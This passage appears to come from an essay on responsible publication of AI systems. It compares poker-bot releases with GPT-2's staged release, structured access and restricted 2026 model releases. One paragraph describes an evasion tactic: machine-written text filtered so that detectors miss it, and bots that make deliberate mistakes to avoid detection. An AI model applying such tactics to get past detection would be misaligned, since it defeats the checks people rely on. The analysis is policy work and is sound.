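| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report | 6.91 |

The scores, which OpenAI reported with the final release, come from a Cornell University survey of how credible people found the text. The last step roughly doubled the size of the model but raised the score by only 0.19, compared with 0.65 for the step before. The scores gave OpenAI some idea of how much harm each release would add, although they measured only credibility. No poker group is known to have measured how much more its program would win from ordinary online players than the software that cheats already had.

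OpenAI also looked for people planning to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguished people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was carrying them out. They acknowledged that they could easily have missed the most skilled groups. Anyone monitoring poker forums for a copy of Pluribus would have the same problem, because the owner of a winning bot has good reason to keep it secret.

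Four outside institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could use them. Researchers at one of them, the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up the ideologies fairly quickly. OpenAI's standard agreement required each partner to report on its work every four weeks and to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

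Much of the remaining work was on detection. The simple detector could distinguish the smallest model's unrestricted output from human writing 88% of the time, but managed only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November, a detector that OpenAI had built from a different language model reached about 95% on the largest GPT-2. That would still produce many false alarms if machine-written text were rare. Suppose one text in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. The share of flagged texts that are really machine-written is then

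$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%.$$

Poker sites have the same difficulty when they search for a small number of bots among many honest players.

### How outsiders responded to the delay

In August, OpenAI noted that nobody had publicly released a model as large as its biggest, though several organizations had built systems that could train one. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of their own version. They pointed out that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to replicate. Their release cut the protection from OpenAI's nine-month delay to about six months, at least against anyone satisfied with a similar model.

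Another student, Connor Leahy, also rebuilt the largest model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) says that Leahy wanted to help establish norms for responsible release. OpenAI's delay therefore depended partly on other people's restraint. Poker researchers could count on less restraint, because a cheat who rebuilt their program stood to make money.

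OpenAI kept to its original plan even though other groups had released larger models since August. It wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, so by then preventing misuse was not the only reason for the delay.

Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of planned misuse and concluded that staging mostly affected people with low or moderate skills. They wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results. They also recommended that laboratories talk to each other more about unpublished work. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI hadn't known whether or how soon others would publish something similar.

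Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which counted OpenAI as a member, called the staged release "a useful experiment," according to MIT Technology Review. But Vanya Cohen, who had helped build the Brown University version, thought withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the staged release helped, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released all four sizes in February.

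A poker group could not easily have copied GPT-2's staged release. Releasing the smallest GPT-2 first was a fairly safe way to learn how people would use the larger versions, because it wrote less convincingly. But a weaker poker program may still beat most people online. Alberta's 2008 Polaris would probably have won nearly as much from ordinary players as Cepheus. A fixed delay would have been more useful in poker. The researchers could have given poker sites a private copy to generate millions of hands and test their bot detection, then published the code a year or two later.

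### When publication helps attackers

Staged release assumes that defenders can use the extra time. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to check this assumption by asking whether a publication helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps those trying to prevent it. This comparison leaves out other benefits, such as scientific progress, so a group could reasonably publish something even if it would do more to help those who want to cause harm.

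Shevlane and Dafoe mention poker once, as one of several human activities that AI might imitate, and online gambling as one of the places where it might do so. They don't discuss any poker project, and neither do Whittlestone and Ovadya, Crootof, or Solaiman and colleagues, so these writers have not proposed or endorsed the application to poker below.

The most capable cheats could get the knowledge even if researchers withheld it. Bot Farm Corporation's program was beating academic ones by 2013, and anyone could buy a solver from about 2015. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many others have less skill. They add that discoveries do more damage when attackers share them. Poker cheats seem to share little, because a bot's owner loses money if competitors use the same strategy and risks detection if their accounts play alike.

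Shevlane and Dafoe do not think researchers should justify a release by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier publications have already done most of the damage. They think researchers should ask what the whole field should decide. The marginal-risk argument about ReBeL was instead about what one program would add to existing ones. If every group considers only its own contribution, each may find that it adds little, and together they may release a great deal. The main no-limit research teams from DeepStack onward all kept their hold'em code private, but they had not agreed to do so, and their choices did not bind Slumbot's developer or the companies selling solvers.

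A publication most helps people, including attackers, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a release help different people.

| What a group publishes | Who gains most | Poker example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Skilled people who could not have found them alone | An experienced bot maker reading the Pluribus paper |
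| Code | People who could run a program but not rebuild it from a paper | A cheat with the Pluribus code and $144 for training |
| Trained strategy or weights | People who cannot afford the training | A cheat with ReBeL's network, which took hundreds of graphics processors to train |

The most sensitive part therefore varies by program. It was the code in Pluribus and, in Cepheus, the trained strategy, which the University of Alberta let anyone look up for free.

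**Do defenders learn anything useful?** Poker sites had known about bots since at least 2004, so they didn't need publication to warn them of the danger. The largest had also hired people from the field, and they could buy the same solvers as their customers. The Pluribus code would have helped them generate far more examples of its play than the 10,000 hands in the main experiment, but the researchers could have arranged this privately, as OpenAI did with its partners.

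It is also unclear how much defenders need the attacker's own program. The University of Washington researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator, argued that the best defence against such a model was the model itself. But OpenAI got better results by building its detector from a different kind of model. Poker sites can likewise compare a suspect's play with a commercial solver's, though they might miss a bot that deliberately plays differently from the solver.

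Researchers who find a flaw in software can usually expect its makers to fix it within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the case of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Poker sites can't remove their weakness, because strangers play over the internet and the sites can't see who or what is making the decisions. They have to rely on detection and penalties.

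Detection can also lead to an arms race. When the Grover team discarded articles that their detector recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A bot could similarly evade detection by making deliberate mistakes or copying human betting habits. Unlike disguising a fake article, though, disguising a bot may make it less effective, since every deliberate mistake reduces its winnings.

A single poker site can act quickly against cheating because it records every hand, controls the software its customers use and can close an account at once. GGPoker began enforcing its ban on trackers less than seven weeks after announcing it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a harder case, in which a criminal imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Nobody controls all telephone calls, and checking them for artificial voices would require a lot of surveillance. But poker has many operators,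 some of whom reportedly tolerated bots, so a good detection method may never reach the sites that need it most.

Releasing the Pluribus code would probably have helped cheats more than sites. The sites already had most of the knowledge they needed, while less skilled cheats lacked a complete program. Cepheus was different because hardly anyone played its game for money, so even a large advantage for cheats could do little harm. The framework therefore gives some support to both decisions.

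### Using a system without holding it

A developer can also let people use a system without releasing its code and weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this as controlled, arm's-length interaction. The developer has to restrict what users can do and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Shevlane thinks this works best when the system runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer has more control.

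The history of poker software supports his point. According to Kushner, hackers extracted Alberta's code from programs that ran on customers' computers. The audience at the Libratus demonstration could not do this because the program stayed in Pittsburgh.

Keeping the code on a server doesn't prevent cheating by itself. A cheat doesn't need a copy of the program if he can get an answer from it before his turn ends, as with Cepheus's website.

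One possible restriction is to delay the answers so that they arrive too late for a player in the middle of a hand but are still useful to a student reviewing yesterday's hands. This would make real-time assistance less convenient without ruling it out, because a cheat could collect answers to common situations in advance. Fedor Kruse's housemates accused him of using prepared answers of this kind. Prepared answers would cover less of a game like no-limit than of a small one, so a delay would protect no-limit better.

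### Restricted releases in 2026

Developers of general AI models now use structured access on a much larger scale. Anthropic initially gave only a handful of organizations access to its Mythos model because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version called Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As in a staged release, wider access followed a period of work on safeguards, though Axios doesn't mention a timetable fixed in advance.

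Access to some AI systems now depends partly on the user's purpose. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The two versions cost the same, but customers need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos.

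This approach depends on being able to block dangerous uses while leaving the others available. A general model has thousands of other uses, but a hold'em program has very few. It gives the same advice to someone studying a hand as to someone cheating, so a filter on its answers couldn't distinguish the two. The Liar's Dice version of ReBeL is perhaps the closest equivalent to Fable, since it let people use the method without the part that worried its creators. But users could change ReBeL's code, while Anthropic's customers can't change Fable's.

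A solver company could copy the Mythos programme more directly by verifying its customers. It might ask for their account names on poker sites and let the sites check when each customer used the solver. Customers could lie or use another person's account, but that would take more effort than opening the solver in a second window.

Anthropic has also restricted research findings. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, limited access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also tightened security around their most capable models.

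The poker groups did almost the opposite, publishing their methods and withholding the finished programs. The difference makes sense partly because knowing how to break a widely used form of cryptography gives a skilled attacker most of what they need, whereas someone who learns how Pluribus works still has months of engineering to do. Commercial solvers also already provide some of the same advantage.

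The two companies can also wait for organizations to adopt a fix. Newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, an effective solution exists but is slow to spread, so secrecy can prevent harm while people adopt it. The Pluribus team had no similar fix to wait for, which may be one reason it never set a date for releasing the code.

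Secrecy may not last long enough in cryptography either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they don't say whether they found the same ones. They acknowledge that American laboratories aren't alone in doing this research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a reason to act quickly, and both companies support the government's call to speed up the move to the new standards.

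### Who decides what is too dangerous

In all these decisions, an organization may exaggerate a danger because secrecy also serves its own interests, a problem Crootof calls pretext. She suggests that researchers explain what their system can do and why they are withholding parts of it, so that others can judge whether the concern is credible. Brown and Sandholm did this to a reasonable extent by giving their reason and disclosing their commercial interests, but readers could not tell how much choice the two researchers had without seeing the licences.

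Whittlestone and Ovadya want established processes to stop laboratories from citing the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that outside auditors could criticize a system without fear that its developer would end their access. No such board is known to have reviewed the poker programs. Anthropic runs its own approval programmes for Mythos. The two companies consulted the US government about what to disclose on cryptography and when.

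### The case for and against generalizing from poker

Poker is a useful precedent because the danger existed before the researchers built their programs. People had sold bots since 2004, and poker sites had banned them. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, by contrast, it had to guess who might misuse a new kind of tool. Few other areas of AI have such a clear, small-scale history. Poker has several programs with related methods and different release decisions, and many of the later copies can be dated. In heads-up no-limit, matches also give a rough measure of how good the copies were.

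The possible harm from a poker program is unusually easy to contain. Crootof recommends considering how large and lasting a harm might be, whether anyone can correct it and whether its victims are likely to notice. A poker cheat takes money, which a site can sometimes return, and he needs an account, which the site can close. Only the last of Crootof's criteria counts against releasing a poker program, because players can seldom tell that they have lost to one. Someone who uses a language model to spread disinformation can move between email, social media and websites. No operator can exclude him from all of them, and a refund cannot undo the effects of the disinformation.

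Withholding a poker program also does society relatively little harm. Researchers lose a useful tool, but most can study the methods on other games. GPT-2's early users applied it to writing, grammar correction and code completion, among other things. Keeping a general model private may prevent many such benefits, so a decision that was reasonable for Pluribus could be too cautious elsewhere. The same decision might not be cautious enough for a model that could help people cause deaths, since the Pluribus team still published several pages of pseudocode.

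Pluribus is also a poor guide to which part of a system a developer should withhold, because it was so cheap to train. When a model costs many millions of dollars to train, few people could use the code alone, so the developer could publish much more of it and still protect the weights.
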